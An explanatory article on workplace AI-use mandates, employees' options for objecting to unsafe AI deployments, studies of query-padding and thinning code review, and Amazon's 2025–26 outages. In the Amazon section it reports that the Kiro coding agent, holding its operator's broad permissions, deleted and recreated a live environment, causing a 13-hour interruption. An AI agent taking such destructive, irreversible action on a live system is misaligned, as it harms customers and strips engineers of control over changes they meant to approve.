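# Employer AI mandates and the professional duty to refuse unsafe automation

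## AI mandates at work and the ways an employee can object

An AI mandate is an employer's requirement that staff use artificial intelligence in their work. Some software companies imposed one as early as 2023, and consultancies, retailers and manufacturers have since followed. Some mandates only state an expectation, while others set a monthly quota or can lead to dismissal for employees who don't comply. Most concern ordinary office tools, such as a chatbot that drafts text or an assistant that suggests lines of code. Newer ones extend to AI agents, which change code, run commands or take other actions on their own.

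Unlike most office workers, engineers under an AI mandate have professional codes of ethics that require them to put public safety ahead of their employer's wishes. This usually causes no conflict, because accepting a suggested line in a draft harms nobody outside the company. Conflict arises when an employer orders a system into real use, where its errors can affect other people, and the engineer believes it is unsafe.

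### What employers have required

According to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't*, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo on 20 March 2025 and later posted it on X because, he said, someone was leaking it. In it, he wrote that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify." Fortune (2025) reported that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews, and that teams had to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more people. Lütke set no quota and told staff they were welcome to try opting out, but he said he could not see it working.

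*Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports a podcast interview in which Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, described how he enforced a deadline for setting up the company's new coding assistants. Armstrong had heard that getting every engineer onto the tools might take several quarters. He posted a message telling them all to set the tools up by the end of the week, though they did not yet have to use them daily. He then called a Saturday meeting for those who had not done it. Some had a good reason, such as just getting back from a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," he said. He did not say how many.

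IgniteTech, an enterprise-software company, replaced nearly 80% of its staff between early 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Lichtenberg (2025), in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*, reviewed headcount figures that support the scale. According to the chief executive, Eric Vaughan, the company had spent a fifth of payroll on training and reserved Mondays for AI projects, with no customer calls or budget work, but some employees flatly refused. Technical staff resisted most, often by pointing to things the AI could not do, while sales and marketing staff were keen. In 2025 Vaughan said he did not recommend that other companies replace their workforce this way. By June 2026, he was telling a conference that if he did it again he would start with the replacements (Stoller, 2026, *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*).

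Other employers count usage:

- Accenture began in February 2026 to collect weekly log-ins to its AI tools from some senior employees, and told them that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption", as The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) reported. Staff in 12 European countries are exempt, and so is the division that handles US federal contracts.
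- KPMG's US advisory business, with roughly 10,000 people, set many of them a 75% usage target and gave them a dashboard to compare themselves with colleagues, according to People Matters' *KPMG sets 75% AI usage target for employees via internal dashboard*.
- A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal assistant. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured what followed, including a good deal of padding.
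- Starbucks tied a quarter of its technology staff's bonuses to department-wide goals that include AI adoption, as The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) reported.
- Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, a target that Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* lists among several from early 2026.

Some Chinese companies also require employees to use AI. *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an internet company in Shenzhen where one department requires AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code. The department checks every quarter, and a shortfall can lower the programmer's rating. At another company, designers had to produce at least 40% of their images with AI, and the boss walked past their desks in the afternoon to see whether the tool was open. Some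 workers there and elsewhere pretended to use AI. One told superiors that a plan written by hand was AI output so that they would approve it.

### The partial retreat of 2026

In the first half of 2026, several of the same employers began telling staff to use less AI, mainly because of the bill. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. In the spring, some technology executives had treated heavy token use as a mark of a good employee, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, quotes Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, who said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company spending $200 a month on each of its 20,000 developers, a total of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

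Uber used up its annual budget for one coding tool and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per tool, and Walmart limited use of an in-house agent, according to The Star's report. AT&T restricted some employees' access to a coding assistant (Constantin 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Microsoft followed with token limits in August (Moore 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*). Amazon and Meta dropped leaderboards that ranked employees by tokens used (Landymore 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). An Amazon executive reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The medical-device company halved its quota to 100 queries.

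Duolingo, the language-learning company, is the one clear case in which employees' objections changed the rule. In April 2025, chief executive Luis von Ahn announced that performance reviews would take AI use into account. A year later, he said the company had dropped the measure, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘I’m not going to force you’*. According to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*, staff had asked whether he wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He concluded that reviews should judge how well people did their jobs.

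A spending cap does not give employees a right to decline to use AI, though. An engineer at Uber may reach the cap and still have a manager who wants an agent running by Friday. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers still had quotas, requiring a set number of tokens or a set amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) excerpts the article.

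### What an employer may order

Suppose a hospital manager tells a software engineer to let an AI agent change records in the live scheduling system without a person approving each change first. The agent would move appointments, fill cancelled slots and reassign rooms, and its changes would affect real patients immediately. The engineer expects that it will sometimes cancel an important appointment, such as a chemotherapy session, and that nobody will notice until the patient has missed it.

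A hospital in the United States can generally dismiss an employee who refuses an AI mandate, because most employment is at will, meaning either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Montana is the exception because a statute there requires good cause after a probationary period. Elsewhere an employer generally doesn't need a disciplinary case, which helps explain how a company can go from an announcement to dismissals within a week. The forbidden reasons include discrimination and certain kinds of retaliation. Many states also have a public policy exception, which bars dismissals for reasons that offend a clear public policy. Professionals who refuse unsafe work have had mixed success with this exception in court.

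Employees also have a duty to follow their employer's lawful and reasonable instructions. This duty is older than the at-will rule, and British and Canadian courts recognise it too. An instruction is lawful if carrying it out would not break the law. It is reasonable, roughly, if it falls within the job and does not demand something extreme, such as exposing the worker to serious danger. It does not have to be wise. An order to install a coding assistant easily meets both tests, as does an order to use it more than the employee thinks sensible.

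For this reason employers and courts normally treat refusal as misconduct, often calling it insubordination. The label matters even where an employer could dismiss without it. American states commonly deny or delay unemployment benefits to workers dismissed for misconduct. In Britain an employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair, but a tribunal accepts misconduct as a reason if the employer acted reasonably in dismissing for it. Canadian employers usually owe dismissed workers notice or pay in its place, but serious, deliberate disobedience can release them from that obligation.

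The hospital's instruction is probably lawful. American health-privacy rules require a hospital to control and record access to patient data, but a hospital could follow them fully and still let an agent cancel the wrong appointments. So the engineer may have strong ethical grounds for refusing but weak legal ones.

She may also have little say over the details that would make the plan safer. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied 20 software engineers, half senior and half in their first year of full-time work, through interviews, a debugging exercise and reviews of the juniors' prompts. They concluded that company policies and tool settings determine how much control an engineer keeps over AI before personal preference plays a part. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through LinkedIn and referrals, so it cannot show how common this is, but the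 finding fits the hospital engineer's position reasonably well. An agent that works through an engineer's account can also inherit her permissions, as Radical Compliance points out. The hospital may have given her broad access because it assumed she would hesitate before deleting a day's appointments, but the agent may delete them without hesitating.

### Objecting, refusing, reporting and halting

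People often use "refusing" or "speaking up" for several different acts, each with its own effect and its own risk.

She can object internally by telling her manager or the hospital's patient-safety officer that the plan is unsafe and why. She can also suggest a better plan, such as having a clerk approve the changes the agent proposes, or running the agent for a month on a copy of the system. Objecting this way isn't disobedience, but the instruction stands until someone with authority changes it, and Duolingo's reversal took about a year.

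An employee can refuse to carry out the instruction. The law of misconduct applies to a refusal, however polite. Refusing can have little practical effect, because the manager may ask a colleague instead, and the AI agent goes live anyway.

An employee can report outside the organisation, for instance to a health regulator or a journalist, even if she has complied with the mandate. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so a complaint to the safety officer may also count. Whether a statute protects her depends heavily on whom she told and what she reported.

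Finally, once the agent is running, she can halt it by revoking its credentials. No other step protects patients so quickly. To do it properly she needs stop authority, a recognised power to halt work or a system without first getting permission. Many engineers lack this power even though they have the passwords to stop a system. Unlike refusing, switching the agent off at noon could leave clinics that rely on it with a half-rewritten schedule. The hospital may also see an unauthorised halt as interference with a live medical system.

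Pretending to comply differs from objecting openly, because an employee who pads a query count escapes the quota without the employer learning why. The software company Writer, which sells AI agents, reported in a 2025 survey that one in three workers had "actively sabotaged" their employer's AI rollout. Lichtenberg's account of the survey groups refusing to use the tools, deliberately producing poor work and avoiding training together as sabotage. The figure therefore cannot show how many people refused openly or how many had a safety reason.

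### Unhelpful, wrong or dangerous

An employee's reason for objecting to an AI mandate matters as much as the objection itself. Many complaints are that the tools aren't useful. Two people familiar with Accenture's policy criticised the usefulness of its tools and claimed that some were "broken slop generators". Radical Compliance quotes a complaint from an employee of the payments company Block: "If the tool were good, we'd all just use it." These critics may well be right, but an employer is generally entitled to spend its own money and its employees' time on a poor tool, and a better tool would resolve the complaint.

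Other people object to using AI at all. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, became the first Humanist to obtain an exemption from AI use under Title VII, the federal law against religious and other discrimination at work, according to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, obtained one as a Unitarian Universalist with environmental and ethical objections. Both employers agreed to the exemptions, so neither case set a legal precedent, according to *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026). A personal exemption fully resolves this kind of objection, even if everyone else in the office uses AI.

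Exempting the hospital engineer from the mandate would not resolve her objection, which is that this particular use of AI endangers patients. They would be just as exposed if a colleague set up the agent, so she needs a safeguard or a decision not to deploy it. Of the objections to a mandate, only this one involves the professional duty to protect the public. It has little to do with her opinion of AI, and she might use a coding assistant all day and meet every quota her employer sets.

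The complaint that a tool doesn't work can be part of a safety objection. A tool that invents facts is a nuisance in a sales presentation but a hazard in a hospital schedule. IgniteTech's technical staff talked about what the AI could not do, which Vaughan counted as resistance, but nothing in his account suggests that they feared for anyone's safety. An engineer who does fear for someone's safety should say who could be hurt and how, because a manager who has heard months of complaints about bad tools may otherwise mistake her warning for another one.

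## Two companies that set AI-use targets, and what researchers measured

Many AI mandates give employees a number to reach, such as queries per month or code changes per engineer, and leave them to work out how. Unlike the hospital engineer, these employees have no unsafe instruction to object to, but the target may still make their work less safe, depending on what they stop doing to meet it. Two groups of researchers have had enough access to a company's internal records to study this.

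### A quota on queries

The company that required 200 AI queries a month is a Chinese maker of cardiovascular devices. Its assistant ran on DeepSeek's language models, which the company had trained further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. According to Gong and colleagues, a salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. In March 2025, the first month, only 14.8% of eligible employees sent any queries.

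On 31 March the chief executive's office made use of the AI assistant compulsory. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a teaching case on the same company, employees who fell below 180 queries got a formal warning, and those who did so repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once.

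The company's system recorded the text and time of every query, so the researchers could see how employees reached 200. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8% each. The researchers also found that 31% of queries either repeated, word for word, something the same employee had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work. A language model sorted the queries by topic, and its labels agreed closely with those of three people on a sample of 1,000. Its instructions listed examples of off-task queries, including a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. The true share of padding may be higher, since the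 count missed old questions that employees had slightly reworded.

Three months into the mandate, branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and headquarters halved the quota. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept enforcing 200 until at least December. The researchers could therefore compare, in any month, how behaviour had changed among employees whose branch had switched and among those still under the old quota.

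Lowering the quota cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 26 of those 29. Work-related queries fell by fewer than three, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The number of queries scored most relevant to the employee's job rose.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual output the researchers could see. The estimate covers just over 500 people in eight branches, and the plausible range is about 1% to 14%. Dropping any one branch barely changes the estimate. The researchers can't tell whether the gain came from time saved, better questions or a calmer end of the month. They also can't tell whether the original mandate did more good than harm, because it began everywhere on the same day and left no comparison group.

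Research engineers had the same quota as the sales staff, but the researchers had no measure of the engineers' errors, so these findings are not evidence about the safety of the company's devices. If making 200 queries a month took enough of the salespeople's time to reduce their sales, it presumably took engineers' time as well, and nobody knows how they would have used that time.

Amazon staff also gamed an AI-use leaderboard that the company later dropped, and their gaming drove up computing costs, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but some feared that managers were watching it anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. In October the company was still warning engineers not to treat token counts as performance targets, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon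 Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Fortune's article cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. These press accounts show that padding happens, but only Gong and colleagues measured how much of it there was.

### A target for merged code

Merged code is harder to fake than a query count, which an employee can pad alone because nobody else has to accept a query. At most software companies, a developer who wants to change the product opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before it is merged, or added to the main code.

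In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software emailed the engineering staff a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company shared the data but took no part in the analysis.

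Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from AI. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive before they started using it.

So He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before first using an AI tool and 30 afterwards, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. Something other than the new tool, perhaps pressure from the target itself, raised output by a fifth. Only the gain beyond that, from 24 to 30, or 25%, counts as the effect of starting to use AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.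 This version is "staggered" because developers started in different months, so the researchers lined them up by their own starting dates rather than by the date of the email. Gong and colleagues used the same method to compare branches instead of developers.

The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have changed at the same rate. The researchers checked the months before each developer started using AI and found no sign that future users were already pulling ahead. This check can't rule out that some developers took up AI and resolved to work harder in the same month.

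In the researchers' main estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Around 12% came as soon as the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Stricter versions of the method gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant, so the evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for how much. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026. It may also have come from AI, for instance from better models, but the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Output barely changed around the date of the email.

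He and colleagues also tested for gaming, and their result differs from the medical-device company's. Developers could have split one change into several small ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. People worked about one more day a month and somewhat more often outside normal hours, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. The extra code seems to have been real work, though the researchers could not measure how much of it was worth having. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, so other companies would probably gain less.

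### Fewer people checking more code

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request had also become longer, so the amount of code each reviewer had to check more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied | Before | By the end |
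|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Those reviewers may have read the code, but comments are how reviewers ask why the code does something or point out a case the author missed. Part of the shift was due to company policy, because late in the period some changes began to go through AI review and automatic approval. The measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, did not capture any of these changes in review.

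The evidence that the target caused the thinner review is weaker than the evidence that AI raised output. Review changed across the whole company at about the same time, so the comparison between developers doesn't apply, and the figures in the table only compare before and after. A company with the same tools and no target might have seen a similar change.

Reviewers elsewhere do report pressure, however. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13% less often. Similarly, 47% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often, and 19% less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they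 don't want a review." Another, discussing what performance reviews reward, mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week. A third described an AI-written fix that solved its own problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. About 9% of the people the researchers emailed gave usable answers, so the most burdened may be over-represented.

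Suppose the hospital sets the same target for its scheduling software. An AI agent writes a change that releases a patient's slot as soon as a transport booking fails. The code passes its tests. The reviewer, who has twice her usual number of changes to review, sees nothing odd and approves it. In a quieter month she might have asked what happens to a chemotherapy patient whose ambulance is late. No manager told her to skip that question, so neither she nor the developer had an unsafe order to refuse.

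### Whether quality held

He and colleagues looked for damage and found none. Their main indicator was the revert, a pull request that undoes an earlier one. If thinner review had let in many more bad changes, reverts should have made up a growing share of all pull requests, but their share stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. These developers were about five percentage points more likely than others to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to open new features, by nearly the same margin, because they were busier overall. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

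There are other reasons to doubt that much was lost. Before the target, half of all pull requests already got only a silent approval, so the old check was weaker than the 89% suggests. AI reviewers have also improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave them past code changes that contained a bug people later confirmed, without telling them a bug was there. On open-source code, the best reviewer in July 2026 needed no more than five comments to catch 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for the best reviewer in February. The July reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that had got past the original review and surfaced only after merging. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of those who answered thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

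Those scores are less reassuring for this company. Its automated reviews overtook human ones in 2025, when the best AI reviewers would probably have caught fewer than half the bugs in such a test. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes, and that their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on one company's private code. The company that set the target also had private code, and its changes were getting larger.

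Not every study finds that human review is declining. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes on public GitHub projects with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. They warn that the comparison with human-written code can reverse depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a general decline in human review in open-source AI projects, with fewer comments per thousand lines even on changes that show no trace of AI.

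The safety argument depends on the flat revert rate, which counts only mistakes that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and decided to undo. It leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed yet and those a developer repaired with a new fix. Bug fixes were the fastest-growing type of pull request, at 2.6 times their earlier number per developer, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. The rate also counts undoing a misspelt button the same as undoing a change that took the service down.

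The number of reverts also grew, even though their share of pull requests stayed flat. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. That is an improvement in the company's figures, but a patient's risk depends on how many bad changes reach the scheduling system in a month, regardless of how many good ones arrive with them. The evidence is fairly reassuring for customer-support software, but a flat revert share over ten months is very weak evidence of safety for a system in which one rare error can injure someone.

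He and colleagues recommend that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target, and decide in advance which changes can go out without a human reading them. Amazon's sign-off rule is one attempt to set that boundary. The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed favoured giving reviewers more support and making authors check their own work first. Those who used AI to review found it no easier to keep up. Without waiting for a policy, the hospital engineer can ask what share of last month's changes to the scheduling system received a written comment from a person. The hospital's records should provide that figure in an afternoon.

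## Amazon's coding agent, the outages and the sign-off rule

In the winter of 2025–26, Amazon had to explain several failures of live systems in which its own AI tools had some part. The company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. The failures delayed customers but did not endanger them. They matter here because outsiders can see in unusual detail who could and could not have stopped a bad change before it took effect.

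Amazon's leaders promoted Kiro, an AI coding agent the company released in July 2025. They tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo that made Kiro the recommended tool and ruled out support for any more tools from outside companies. Two senior vice presidents signed it, Peter DeSantis of the cloud division Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Dave Treadwell, who oversees the retail site's technology. Some employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of errors, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

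### The interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning roughly the whole set-up in which the service runs.

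Programmers often rebuild a test copy of a system, which clears out accumulated faults without disrupting anyone. Rebuilding a live system leaves customers without service until the work is finished.

According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro was able to do this because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The sources said a change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers did not have to get it. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

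Amazon published a rebuttal within a day or so. It blamed the interruption on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an engineer takes on for a task). Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

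That denial was narrower than it sounded. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides agree that engineers were using Kiro, that the role gave wider permissions than expected, and that Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only afterwards. They disagree about the cause, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

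Amazon is right that the permissions were dangerous with or without AI, because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. Ordinary automation can also do far more damage than Kiro did, as in October 2025, when a bug in AWS's automation software caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. But unlike someone typing a delete command, an engineer who tells an agent to fix a fault may learn its method only when the service disappears. An overly broad role is therefore a bigger mistake when an agent uses it, as in the hospital example. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

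By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, but users can configure which actions it may take. Amazon's public statements did not make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked or somebody had set Kiro to go ahead without asking. The first would be a lapse of attention, and the second a decision that the engineer may or may not have made. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem, but AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack.

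### The retail site in March 2026

On 5 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's retail site could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* puts the number of customers affected in the millions. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in one week.

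The following Tuesday, Treadwell reviewed the outages at a weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for that meeting. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Citing internal documents obtained by CNBC, she adds that Treadwell acknowledged Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

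Amazon also responded to this report, saying that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial assertions.

In the same statement, Amazon says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice. Amazon may have meant that the old wiki page would have misled anyone who read it, but a person reading the page directly might have noticed how old it was.

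The deletion does not show whether the claim was true. Someone may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or may have removed a claim that the evidence did not support. Amazon's count of one and the deleted line could both be accurate, because the count covers only that week's incidents and the line covered several months. Amazon did not say how many of the earlier incidents involved AI.

### Whose error was it?

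"User error" describes the last step of the December interruption. If the engineer told Kiro to go ahead without checking its plan, she made a mistake that the default prompt was meant to catch. But other people had already made several decisions that turned this mistake into a 13-hour interruption.

- Leaders set the 80% target and watched the figures. Nobody has reported that the engineer used Kiro to meet the target, and she might have used it anyway. But a company that wants nearly all its developers to use AI every week should expect many of them to use it on live systems, including some who don't yet know how it fails.
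- DeSantis and Treadwell recommended this particular tool to everyone. The interruption came a few weeks after their memo.
- AWS gave the agent its operator's permissions. A person or a team also created the role that turned out to be too broad. Amazon has not said who, and it may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro.
- AWS did not require a second approval for the change. An individual engineer doesn't decide that.

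One way to divide the responsibility is to imagine a different engineer, equally skilled and tired, working that day. The permissions and the missing review would have been the same, and one careless approval would have had the same result. A company can make such mistakes less frequent, but it can't eliminate them. Whether a mistake takes down a service depends mostly on the controls in place, which management chooses.

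Amazon's response supports this reading. It introduced mandatory peer review and staff training, and only the training is aimed at the user. In March it wrote that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have", which comes close to conceding the point. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, an independent commentary from Last Week in AWS, compared Amazon's first rebuttal to "firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning".

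Amazon had the power to require a second reviewer before December. It could reply that it routinely fixes controls after every incident without admitting anything about the cause, which is a fair point about its motives but doesn't change its responsibility for the earlier controls. People often blame the worker nearest the machine, as they have after crashes of driverless cars, and the phrase "user error" can discourage readers from looking for other causes. Amazon's statement, though, did not name the engineer or mention any discipline.

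### The sign-off rule

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell also told staff by email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Rogelberg that these engineers need no such approval, and in its published statement it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false.

The newspaper based this claim on an email from a named executive, so a plan like this probably existed. Treadwell may have dropped it, or it may have survived in a different form. Business Insider, also citing internal documents, reported that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV reported that the reset required engineers to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. As described, the reset applies to any change to those systems,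 whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore have imposed it and still truthfully denied creating a rule for engineers who use AI.

That leaves three arrangements that are easy to confuse:

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who can refuse | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, after December | Access to live AWS systems | A "peer", not defined | Announced it |
| Senior sign-off, reported in March | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | A more senior engineer | Denies that it exists |
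| Code safety reset, reported in March | Changes to about 335 critical retail systems, for 90 days | Either of two reviewers | Disputes that AI-written code caused the outages |

Each is a limited form of stop authority, because a reviewer can block a change by withholding approval, without anyone's permission. The power covers only changes that have not gone live, so a reviewer who spots the problem an hour after deployment gains no right to switch the system off.

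The reported sign-off rule would also have given junior engineers no power to refuse, but it would have helped one whose manager insisted on an unsafe change, because someone more senior would have had to approve it. Senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes would apparently have gone through as before. Amazon has not disclosed the rank of the engineer in the December interruption, so nobody outside the company knows whether the rule would have applied.

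The March incident shows another gap in the sign-off rule. The engineer had followed an AI tool's advice, but no AI had written any code. A rule for "AI-assisted changes" would cover that only if engineers had to declare every question they asked an assistant. They would have mixed reasons to do so, because a usage target rewards recorded AI use, while a sign-off rule makes engineers wait for approval when they declare it.

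Peer review for "production access" has a similar weakness if the phrase is meant literally, because approving access is different from approving an action. At the hospital in the running example, a colleague might approve the scheduling agent's log-in at 9 a.m. and be in a meeting at 11, when the agent starts deleting appointments. She would need to see the planned deletions before they ran. The Stack also pointed out that Amazon had not explained who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

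### What reviewers have time for

A reviewer's power to refuse a change is of little use if she has no time to read it. None of the reports mentions extra time for reviewers at Amazon. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers according to Roytburg, and another 16,000 in January. AI use rose over the same period, and by about May 2026 Amazon claimed that 83% of its engineers used Kiro. At that level, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would cover most of what junior engineers produce. Amazon has published nothing comparable to the data He and colleagues used to show that human review declined at another company, so outsiders can't tell whether it also declined at Amazon.

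Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity researcher at King's College London, told Rogelberg that such tools can produce code faster but may disrupt how a company checks and deploys it. He objected to "speed for its own sake", not to deploying AI.

Reviewers also have to account for their own output. *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Amazon's performance reviews ask corporate staff to list three to five accomplishments, with specific examples of what they delivered. An engineer can list a feature by name, even if a reviewer delayed it. Stopping a dangerous change is also valuable, but it is harder to list because the reviewer may have no proof that the change would have caused an outage.

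In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo Amazon published in October 2026, the company's senior engineers acknowledged that it had sometimes relied on token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes and reviews, and called these metrics "deeply flawed" (Terkowitz, 2026). A count of reviews gives a two-minute approval the same credit as an hour-long review that finds a reason to refuse.

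The memo still called it appropriate to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about careers and performance, and it described teams and individuals who neither adopt AI nor raise their output as "falling behind". Managers were to look closely at the tenth of users with the lowest adoption, to understand why it was low, and at the heaviest users, to check that their delivery had risen to match. In *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, Tilo (2026) observed that the memo did not say whether formal reviews or promotions use these figures.

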